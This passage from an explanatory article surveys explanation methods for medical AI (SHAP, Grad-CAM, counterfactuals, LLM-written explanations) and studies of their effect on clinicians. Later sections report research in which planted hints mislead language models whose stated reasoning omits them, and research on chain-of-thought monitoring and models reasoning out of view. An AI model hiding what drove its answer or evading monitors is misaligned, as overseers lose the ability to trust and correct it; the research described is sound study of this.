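The two values add up to the 50-point rise, as Shapley values always do. Lundberg and Lee show that among explanations that give each input one number, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions. The numbers must add up to the output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's number must not fall when the model changes to give that input more influence.

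Real models usually have more inputs, which makes the sum much longer. Twelve inputs form 4,096 groups and 30 form more than a billion, so programs usually work from a sample of the groups, although a fast exact method exists for models made of decision trees. Most models also can't run with inputs missing, so the program fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the results. A real SHAP chart therefore starts from the average prediction, not from the prediction for a patient with no signs. If the program fills each gap independently, it may test the model on impossible patients, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilos.

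*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) shows a finished chart for a patient with suspected liver disease. The chart starts at the average prediction and moves up or down by one bar for each blood value. The liver enzymes AST and GGT raise the prediction by 0.30 and 0.20, a third enzyme, ALT, lowers it by 0.03, and the remaining bars bring it to this patient's score of 0.76.

### Two easy ways to misread the chart

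A chart for the invented patient would show a 20-point bar for fever and a 30-point bar for low blood pressure. Removing the fever would lower the predicted risk by 30 points, to the model's figure of 30 percent for low blood pressure alone, but many readers would infer from the chart that the risk would fall by only 20 points, to 40 percent. Removing only the low blood pressure would lower the risk by 40 points. These two drops add up to 70 points, while the bars add up to only 50. As with the drug and the weak kidneys earlier, part of the risk (here 20 points) exists only when both signs are present. Each drop includes all of that part, whereas Shapley's rule gives half of it to each sign.

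The bar can even point the wrong way. Lundberg and Lee asked people online to divide the credit for a "sickness score", which was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a person with both, Shapley's rule gives each symptom +1, and people's answers matched SHAP much better than they matched rival methods. Yet if that person stopped coughing, the score would rise from 2 to 5. People who haven't seen the scoring rule can agree with SHAP about the credit and still be badly wrong about what would happen without the cough.

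The chart also does not show the effect of treatment, just as the HIV example did not show the effect of housing. Suppose a nurse gives the patient paracetamol and the temperature returns to normal. The model now puts the risk at 30 percent, but if an infection caused both signs, the patient still has it. Neither the 20-point bar nor the 30-point drop estimates the drug's effect on the patient.

### Heat maps

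For a scan, a list of inputs would be a list of pixels, so programs instead colour the areas of the image that influenced the decision. A common method is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016).

An image-recognition network detects edges and textures first, then larger patterns. Near the end, it produces many small grids of numbers, each recording where in the image one learned pattern appears and how strongly. Suppose the network has classified a chest X-ray as pneumonia. Grad-CAM computes how much the pneumonia score would change if the number in each cell rose slightly, and averages these figures over each grid to get that grid's weight. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero. Finally, it stretches the result over the X-ray and colours the cells with the highest totals most strongly.

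For example, suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 5 in the two grids gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, and lights up on the map. A cell with values of 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which the program replaces with zero, leaving the cell blank. A blank area can therefore mean either that the region had no influence or that it counted against pneumonia.

The maps are also much coarser than they look. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is 14 cells wide and 14 high. On an X-ray 35 centimetres across, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide, and the smooth outline around a suspicious spot comes from stretching the grid to fit the image. The program makes a separate map for each possible finding, so a radiologist needs to know whether a map is for pneumonia or for fluid.

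A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's decision, but not what about that part mattered. If it highlights the lower left lung, the model could have been responding to a shadow, a rib or a pacemaker wire. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how much people learn from two other kinds of heat map. They trained networks on photographs with captions written on them, then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the words. Fifty people looked at the heat maps and judged which had mattered more. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

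### Similar cases

Software can also show doctors similar cases from earlier patients. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a search tool for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. A neural network turns each stored image into a list of 128 numbers. These work like map coordinates, and the tool treats images with nearby coordinates as similar. When a pathologist submits a new image, the tool computes its coordinates, finds the nearest stored images and shows them with their diagnoses, about 15 per page. One pathologist wanted this kind of search as a safety net, to check "what else could this look like?"

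The tool shows what similar-looking cases turned out to be. It makes no diagnosis itself, so its results don't explain one. To explain another model's diagnosis with old cases, a program would have to measure similarity using that model's own internal numbers.

Images that are similar according to the network may not be similar to a doctor. The network might match two samples because both are inflamed, when the pathologist wants to compare the glands. Cai and colleagues therefore let pathologists refine the search by cropping the image to the part that matters, marking good matches to get more like them, or moving sliders for medical features such as fused glands. Some pathologists used these controls to find out how the search worked.

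The share of neighbours with cancer is also easy to mistake for the patient's probability of cancer. An archive may hold a far higher proportion of cancers than the clinic normally sees, so finding cancer in 12 of 15 neighbours doesn't mean the patient has an 80 percent chance of it.

### Concepts with names

Radiologists understand a term like "bone spur" much more readily than a set of pixels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that must first estimate such features and then base their answer on them. They trained one on knee X-rays that radiologists had already graded for arthritis and for ten features, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. One part of the network estimates the ten features from the image, and another computes the arthritis grade from those estimates alone. Kelly and colleagues' mental health model uses the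 same idea, with questionnaire totals as its middle layer.

The radiologist sees the grade and the ten estimates, and can change the estimates. If the "bone spur" is really a flaw in the image, she sets that estimate to zero and the software recalculates the grade. This shows her which features the model detected and how much they affected the grade. On the knee X-rays, the method was no less accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 of a grade compared with 0.44. It was less accurate when Koh and colleagues tried it on photographs of 200 bird species. The best version misidentified 19.9 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network. The part that estimates the features from the image is still a black box, and people must first label the features in the training images.

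Editing an estimate changes the model's output but not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that might rely on swelling because it often accompanies arthritis. Lowering the swelling estimate would then lower the grade, but reducing the swelling in the patient's knee wouldn't cure the arthritis.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology a skin cancer model of this kind, with a scrolling list of features such as "plaque" and "scale" and a slider for each. Seven of the doctors moved a slider at least once. In a companion experiment with a blackjack adviser, 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them. Furby and colleagues found that people came to agree with the model more often but did not become significantly more accurate.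 People also needed to interact with the model several times to understand how it reached its decisions, so those who didn't use the sliders probably understood it less well.

Kim and colleagues developed a test called TCAV for networks already trained without named features. An analyst collects perhaps 30 pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. The program runs both sets through the network and finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates them. It then takes each picture of a zebra, for example, and checks whether a small step in the "stripes" direction would raise the zebra score. The result is the share of zebra pictures where it would. SMILY's sliders use the same kind of direction to move the search.

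A score of 0.8 therefore means that more stripes would push the model towards "zebra" in 80 percent of zebra pictures, not that stripes make up 80 percent of the reason. The score also describes a whole category, so it can't explain one patient's result. Kim and colleagues applied the test to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the test showed that it was responding to a type of aneurysm that belongs to the moderate grade. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give that sign less weight in mild cases, which is a change an engineer could make but a patient waiting for a result couldn't.

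### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to a model's inputs that would have changed its decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who learns that she was refused because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. They had European data protection law in mind, and wanted explanations that people could act on without learning how the model works.

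To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered version of the case that gets the desired output and differs as little as possible from the original. In symbols, it looks for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance from the real case x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people, and add up the results. If incomes typically lie £10,000 from the middle value, a rise of £15,000 counts as 1.5. This measure favours answers that change only one or two things. For one woman in a diabetes data set, the program changed only the result of an insulin test, reporting that a reading of 154.3 would have put her risk score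 at 0.51.

The explanation depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues also explained a model that predicts law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. With a cruder measure of distance, the program suggested that one student could have had an earlier grade average of −1.6. With a better measure, it left the earlier grades unchanged and altered the exam score. For black students it also changed their race to white, which revealed that the model was using race.

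Even with a sensible distance, there is often more than one right answer. Suppose the invented hospital model sends an alert at 50 percent. The patient with fever and low blood pressure is at 60 percent, and both of these statements are true:

- "Without the fever, the risk would have been 30 percent and there would have been no alert."
- "With normal blood pressure, the risk would have been 20 percent and there would have been no alert."

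Each statement describes a change in a single vital sign, and the model doesn't determine which one the nurse should see. A designer could show the change that lowers the risk further, which is the one in blood pressure, or the change that staff can make fastest, or both. Showing both could cause the confusion that Haas and colleagues saw over their table of what-if scenarios. Which statements are true also depends on the threshold. If the hospital lowered it to 25 percent, the statement about fever would become false, leaving only the one about blood pressure, even though the patient and the model had not changed.

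Counterfactuals are good for catching wrong data. An applicant who earns £45,000 and reads that she was refused because she earns £30,000 knows which figure to dispute. Counterfactuals are much less useful for choosing a treatment, for the same reason as SHAP charts. Wachter and colleagues use a method that changes one input and leaves the rest as they were, but a real treatment may affect several. They acknowledge that doctors who want to know which intervention would help may need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model, which is difficult to build.

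### Explanations written by a language model

An LLM can write explanations in two quite different arrangements, though the text on the screen may look the same.

One method is to have the LLM explain its own answer. When a doctor asks why it suggested liver disease, the LLM gives reasons, but no separate program has varied the inputs or measured which ones changed the answer. So the doctor has no figures to compare those reasons with.

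In the other arrangement, a separate model makes the prediction, a method such as SHAP computes the attributions, and the LLM only puts them into words. Someone can then check the text against the attributions. If the SHAP value for AST is +0.30 and the text describes AST as unimportant, the text is wrong. But errors can come from either step, since SHAP may misrepresent the model and the LLM may misrepresent the SHAP values.

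ContextualSHAP is a software package of this second type. It sends OpenAI's GPT-4o the SHAP values and the chart, describes the inputs and the model's purpose, and specifies the preferred language and whether the reader is an expert. A request takes about 15 seconds and costs less than two cents. During development, Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT's explanations sometimes mixed up the average prediction and the prediction for the individual patient, so they added definitions of both to the instructions.

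The LLM can also add information found in neither the model nor the chart. For the liver patient, the text attributes part of the high score to a high GGT level, "possibly due to alcohol use". That is reasonable general medicine, but the model's inputs were blood tests and basic personal details, with nothing about drinking. A patient could easily think the computer had detected a drinking problem.

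Readers still found the ContextualSHAP text easiest to understand. Five lay people and two doctors rated how understandable each version was, from 1 to 5. The lay people's average was 1.55 for the SHAP charts alone, 2.64 with a basic ChatGPT explanation, and 3.28 with the ContextualSHAP text. The doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2, and they preferred short explanations. Seven people are too few to show much, and nobody tested what they had understood. It is a little worrying that lay people's confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose more (from 1.6 to 3.8) than their agreement that the explanation helped them see how it decided (from 1.8 to 3.2).

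Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger comparison in *CHiRPE*. Their system uses transcripts of clinical interviews to identify young people at high risk of psychosis, with over 90 percent accuracy. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated seven ways of presenting the SHAP results, again from 1 to 5.

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
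| Transcript with influential words coloured | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Several short narratives | 4.21 |
| Symptom chart with a short narrative | 4.32 |

The differences among the four best-rated formats were not statistically significant, so the table gives no reason to prefer narratives over sentences. It shows that clinicians dislike attributions for single words, which SHAP normally produces for text. Adding up the same values by symptom raised the rating by more than a point. In written comments, several clinicians asked for shorter explanations, and one wrote, "Instead of a paragraph of text, I'd like dot points." The ratings may be somewhat inflated, since the questionnaire introduced the system as "very exciting".

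The formats that clinicians liked also differ in how closely they follow the calculation. An LLM first summarizes each part of the interview, and the classifier receives only the summaries. The "most influential sentences" are therefore the LLM's words, not the patient's. To write the narratives, another LLM expands on those sentences and illustrates the symptom with a quotation from the original interview, which the classifier never received. In an automatic check, Fong and colleagues found that 6.76 percent of the statements in these narratives, about one in 15, contradicted the source.

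## Do the explanations describe what the system really did?

An explanation can be correct about the patient but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the plastic drain that doctors insert to treat it. Its heat map highlights the edge of the lung, where a radiologist would look, and the lung has in fact collapsed. Everything the radiologist can check is correct, but the network may miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has no drain.

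People can't tell by looking at a heat map whether it describes what the network really did. They usually have no known correct explanation to compare it with either, because they use heat maps when they can't read the network's reasons directly from its calculation. Researchers therefore change the model or the input and check whether the results fit the explanation.

### Scrambling the model

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map after each step. They also trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but learns nothing about what a 3 looks like, so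 its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did a simpler method that colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would move the output. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which draw finer detail, failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled, and looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A neat outline of a bird looks convincing because the photograph contains a bird, whatever the network has learned. With two other methods, the numbers behind the map changed but people could still make out the bird, so someone judging by eye could have missed the difference.

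Passing the test shows that a map depends on the model, but the map could still colour the wrong region. Failing isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a modified test on pictures with two objects, in which one network learned to name a digit and another a shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result from photographs of birds will hold for its scans.

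### Removing what supposedly mattered

Another test is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and run the model again. For a scan, this can mean covering part of the image with a grey box and checking whether the output falls. *Weak Localization of Radiographic Manifestations in Pulmonary Tuberculosis from Chest X-ray* lists this technique among the common ways of locating signs of the disease. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 80. If covering the tenth of the image that the explanation map colours most strongly lowers the score to 40, and covering a random tenth lowers it only to 75, the map marks something the network uses. If both lower it to 75, the map is no better than a random guess.

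The removal test has two weaknesses. An X-ray with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change because of the square itself. The test can also miss an input that the model relies on if another input carries the same information. For example, an invented model might start from a risk of 10 percent, then add 30 points if either an ear thermometer or a forehead thermometer shows a fever, and 10 points if blood pressure is low. For a patient with all three signs, removing either thermometer reading alone changes nothing, because the other still shows the fever. Neither thermometer would seem to matter, although fever accounts for 30 of the 40 points added.

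An easier check is to run the explanation method again. If LIME's top reason changes between two runs on the same patient, a doctor can't treat either answer as the system's reason. But a method can also repeat the same mistake every time. An edge detector, for example, always highlights the same parts of an image, even though it doesn't use the model at all.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

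The best-known medical evaluation, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), compared heat maps from seven methods with experts' markings on X-rays showing ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide a reference, and three others marked the same X-rays so that the software could be compared with human performance. The study measured the overlap between each map and the reference outline, and also the hit rate, which is the share of maps whose most strongly coloured point fell inside the outline.

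All seven methods did worse than the radiologists overall. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29 percent lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its hit rate was 66 percent lower. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists for two findings, including consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

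This comparison measures plausibility, because the radiologists could mark where the disease was but not what the network used. A faithful map for the network that relies on chest drains would highlight the drain and be scored as a miss. Low scores are therefore hard to interpret. In Saporta and colleagues' study, the network detected medical devices visible on the X-ray very well, with an AUC of 0.97, but the strongest point on the map fell on the device only 36 percent of the time. The network may have recognised these patients by something else, in which case the map may have been faithful, or it may have used the device and Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the network or the method was responsible.

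Heat maps still do much worse than radiologists on this measure. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 520 findings from the same collection of Stanford X-rays. Grad-CAM hit the target 57.5 percent of the time with a conventional image network and 38.1 percent with a vision transformer, a newer design, compared with 88.8 percent for radiologists. It passed the scrambling test again with both networks.

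In the newer study, Chapagai and colleagues also examined whether a heat map can warn a reader that the model is wrong. They trained both networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the location. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than on the background. With the conventional network, the maps for false alarms were about as concentrated on the chest as the maps for correct findings.

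The network's own confidence was a better guide than its heat maps. In Hanoi, 57 percent of the conventional network's reported findings were false alarms. The rate was 42 percent among the half it was most confident about, and 50 percent among the half whose maps concentrated most on the chest. At the hospital that supplied the training data, choosing findings by heat map was slightly worse than keeping them all. The measure is crude, since a map that colours the wrong lung scores as well as one that colours the tumour. No radiologists took part, and a careful reader might learn more from the maps than this measure captures.

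More fundamentally, even a faithful heat map may not expose a false alarm. A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, and a faithful map will point to it, which shows a radiologist where to look but not whether the network was right. In the conventional network, the values in the grid behind the Grad-CAM map, before the program blanks out the negative ones, average out to the network's score apart from a constant. The grid is therefore an exact account of the last step of the calculation, though not of the earlier layers, yet it didn't reveal the errors.

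### When two methods disagree

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output of the same model, which researchers call the disagreement problem. It doesn't always mean that one of them has made a mistake. Here are two explanations of the 40 points that the invented fever model added for its patient:

| Input | Fall in risk when removed | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Ear thermometer | 0 | 15 |
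| Forehead thermometer | 0 | 15 |
| Low blood pressure | 10 | 10 |

Low blood pressure ranks first in one column and last in the other, and both columns are correct. The first shows how the system's output would change if one reading were missing, and the second shows how much of the output is attributed to each reading. A nurse who sees only one column, under the heading "main reasons", can't tell which of these it shows.

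Taking a vote among methods doesn't solve this. Chapagai and colleagues compared how strongly three methods concentrated on the chest in each X-ray. For the conventional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed (correlations between 0.66 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), while LIME differed from both. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately well, and Grad-CAM differed from both.

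Rahman and colleagues interviewed Australian intensive-care staff, who mostly tolerated such disagreements. The software in the study predicts whether a patient will set off the hospital's early warning system up to eight hours in advance. Besides the patient described earlier, the staff saw one for whom both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

Three of the 14 said that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. One of them, a senior doctor, also said that information appearing out of context was "sufficient to make me less certain". Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians can use discrepancies as a reason to scrutinise the output, provided the prediction is accurate and the explanations make clinical sense.

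That is a reasonable way to treat an alarm whose main message is "go and see this patient". It is less reassuring if staff act on the reasons themselves, for example by checking the patient's breathing first because it heads the list. The interviews can't show how often this would matter, because every alarm was correct and nobody had a real patient to treat. Because the methods disagree, suppliers also have some freedom to choose whichever one produces the most agreeable reasons. People can also deliberately make explanations that hide what a model relies on.

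### What language models leave out

Researchers can test an LLM's explanation of its own answer by planting a hint in the question. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask again with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." If the model now tends to choose B, the hint has influenced it, because nothing else in the question has changed. The researchers then check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

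This line of research goes back to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that models' explanations often omitted what had influenced the answer. In one of their tests, the correct option was always in the same position in the worked examples, and the models picked up the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out their working in ordinary language (a chain of thought) before they answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports that reasoning models mention hints more often than other LLMs, but still often at rates below 20 percent.

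The position trick no longer seems to work well, at least on medical questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and found almost no effect. But when a plain hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT chose that option 74 percent of the time, Claude 80 percent and Gemini 85 percent. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51 percent of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

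A model trained to follow instructions may treat such a hint as an instruction. Doctors don't normally write the answer into the question, but they do sometimes write wrong diagnoses in patients' notes. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that colleagues can copy such an error from note to note until it reads like established history.

Afolabi and colleagues also ran a removal test. They had each model give up to five reasons for its answer, each with a quotation from the question, then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer. The other reasons may still have mattered, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same disease, and one clue can stand in for another. The researchers accept that removing one reason at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the reasons mattered.

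Linzmayer and Elhadad went further by examining a model's chain of thought separately from the answer it shows the user. They altered 8,627 medical questions by adding either a made-up clinical finding or a bare assertion about which option was correct. They tested a small open model (R1-14B), a larger open one (gpt-oss-120b) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then looked for any mention of the planted text in the output for 1,153 of the questions.

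| Model | Planted text | Chose the wrong option it supported | Visible answer didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | Made-up finding | 63% | 10% |
| R1-14B | Bare assertion | 73% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Made-up finding | 43% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Bare assertion | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | Made-up finding | 21% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | Bare assertion | 49% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the made-up finding did, and it was less likely to appear in the visible answer. GPT-5.4 was the hardest to mislead, but a doctor reading its answers would seldom have seen any sign of the assertion. GPT-5.4 was much less likely to follow an assertion attributed to the patient than one attributed to an authority.

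The chains of thought were far more informative. Those of the two open models mentioned the planted text in 81 to 98 percent of cases. This is much higher than the 2025 figures, but the comparison favors the newer models, because a chain of thought counted as mentioning the text even if it only repeated the made-up finding as fact. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's full chain of thought from users, as other leading companies do with their models. When a second AI model looked for signs of outside influence, it caught 78 percent of the misled answers by reading gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought, but no more than 32 percent by reading any model's visible answers. In both cases it raised false alarms on 5 percent of clean answers. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers based the second model's instructions on the same data.

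Planted text can also slant a chain of thought without appearing in it, so a doctor could read the whole chain without finding what misled the model. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had reached the planted answer without mentioning the planted text. They cut each one off partway, attached the first part to the original question without the planted text, and let the model finish it 30 times. The model still drifted towards the wrong answer. When the planted text had been made-up findings, the model typically gave that answer at least half the time once it had the first third of the reasoning, compared with about 70 percent of the reasoning for bare assertions.

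### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Even a complete chain of thought is useful only if the model does its reasoning there, and models increasingly can reason without it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models better at predicting text are also better at solving problems without writing out any steps. Some changes in model design also improved this ability. Training models with rewards, or on text written by other models, could make them better at controlling what their chain of thought contains. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to oversee, but Wang and colleagues conclude that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

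Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra, a model already in use, does less of its reasoning in visible text.

Training can make a model's stated reasoning a better or worse guide to what it does. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports on three small open models trained to reason more briefly. Their chains of thought mostly became less faithful, although monitoring them still mostly worked. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that made chains of thought more informative about what a model would do. So the decline isn't inevitable, but a hospital that chose an LLM because its reasoning was easy to follow would have to check that reasoning again after every update.

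### Can an unfaithful explanation still help?

One reply is that an explanation can help a doctor be right about the patient even if it misdescribes the model. If an LLM recommends antibiotics because of a raised white cell count, the doctor can look up the count. If it is normal, she has found a mistake, whether or not the count influenced the recommendation. Twelve of the 14 clinicians in the Australian study saw explanations as a prompt to review the patient and weigh other patient information. Orgad and colleagues likewise want to judge explanations by the decisions they make possible, but also consider practical success evidence that an explanation reflects how the model really behaves.

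This is a good reply when the reader has the knowledge, records and time to check the explanation. But accepting it means treating the explanation as a list of claims about the patient and no longer as evidence about the model, much like a note from a colleague who may have reached the conclusion some other way. The doctor can't use it to predict what the model will do with the next patient, or to find out that the model depends on chest drains.

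Checking the claims doesn't always expose a bad recommendation either. Suppose an LLM diagnoses pneumonia in a breathless patient and cites her fever, cough and lung crackles. The doctor confirms all three. But the model took the diagnosis from an old note that someone had copied forward, and the patient has a clot in her lung. The stated reasons are all true, but they leave out the note that the diagnosis came from. To catch the error, the doctor would have to ask what else could cause these symptoms, which she could have done without the explanation.

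The reply is weakest for someone who wants to challenge a decision, like the loan applicant whose lender cited her low income but had another reason. Checking her income would confirm that it was low but wouldn't reveal the other reason.

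## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

To find out whether explanations help clinicians, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make when AI advice comes with an explanation with those they make when the same advice comes without one. Many studies instead compare clinicians working alone with clinicians using an AI system that gives both advice and explanations. If clinicians do better with the system, the improvement may be due entirely to the advice.

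In an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI system's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heat map to explain it. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, report that accuracy rose from 82.5 percent to 87.7 percent with the prediction, and to 88.5 percent with the heat map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the six-point gain, and the other 0.8 was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would therefore give the explanation credit for a gain that came mostly from the prediction. When neurosurgeons changed an answer because of the explanation, the change was a mistake 31 percent of the time.

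### Reading the 2026 review

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Of the 34 that measured clinicians' decisions directly, 23 reported better performance, six had mixed results, four found no change and one found harm. Of the 33 that measured trust, 24 reported an increase.

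The 23 positive results include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent. In at least that study, clinicians did better with an explainable system, but the explanation itself made no clear difference. A hospital therefore can't conclude from this count that adding explanations has a two-in-three chance of helping.

The studies are also small, with ten clinicians or fewer in 33 of the 51, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. A doctor who trusts a system more may also follow its mistakes more, but only six of the studies tested directly whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two found that they do, two found that they make clinicians more likely to accept it, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

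Research on medical AI more widely has the same gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 86 of which compared people working alone with people working with AI. That comparison can help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, so it can't help the hospital decide whether to turn them on.

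### What explanations add on average

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, made the right comparison with 116 clinicians from several countries. The clinicians decided whether each magnified photograph of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI system looks for features that dermatologists already use and diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two of them. Its explanation names the features and outlines them on the photograph, so it stays fairly close to how the system reaches its diagnosis.

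The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 66.2 percent without AI. It rose to 72.3 percent with the AI's diagnosis and to 73.2 percent when an explanation was added. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, but the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system both rose significantly. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63 to 67.9 percent, a difference that may be due to chance.

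In a later experiment in 2025, the same group tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 photographs. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with plain AI advice, a statistically significant difference. Explanations may therefore give a small benefit in this task that the first experiment could not distinguish from chance.

In the largest of these experiments, by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia too readily in patients over 80. Some clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

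Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps may have reduced the loss by about two points, but that difference was not statistically significant. Michigan Engineering wrote in its account of the study that checking explanations for signs of bad advice doesn't work as well as regulators hope.

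In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate fetal age by eye from ultrasound images. The AI system explained its own estimates by showing parts of earlier images that looked similar. The researchers measured the average error in days.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Working alone | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
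|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 35 | 82.5% right | 87.7% right | 88.5% right |
| Chanda and colleagues, first study | 116 | 66.2% (balanced) | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | 457 | 73.0% right | 75.9% right | 77.4% right |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 | 23.5 days off | 15.7 days off | 14.3 days off |

The advice accounted for most of the improvement in all four experiments. The explanations may have helped even less than the last column shows, because the neurosurgeons, skin specialists and sonographers all saw them in the final round, after more practice at the task.

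### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

An average gain of a point or two could mean that explanations hardly affect clinicians, or that they help in some cases and do harm in others. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 senior medical students in Wuhan that distinguished between these possibilities.

Each student worked through 15 cases, for 3,855 decisions in all. Khanna and colleagues call these decisions diagnoses, but describe the cases as prescription scenarios. For each case, the student divided 100 percent among five options according to how likely each was to be right, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and then divided the 100 percent again. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others, chosen at random, also saw reasons for it. Students earned more for putting a high probability on the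 right option, and the payment rule made reporting their true estimates the best strategy. The AI's advice was right 73 percent of the time.

The table gives the average probability that students put on the right option after seeing the advice.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

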